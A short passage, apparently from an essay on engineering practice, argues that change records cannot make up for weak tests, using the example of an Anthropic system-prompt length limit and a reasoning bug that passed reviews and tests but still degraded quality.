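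Records can't make up for poor tests, though. Anthropic's length limit passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations, run during the later investigation, included one with a 3% drop. The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. A reconciliation would have listed a new system prompt and a new build of the program, and the company could honestly have resolved both with its passing test results. The records would still have shortened the search for the cause, because an engineer could have seen which items changed on 26 March and 16 April and tried the old versions again.
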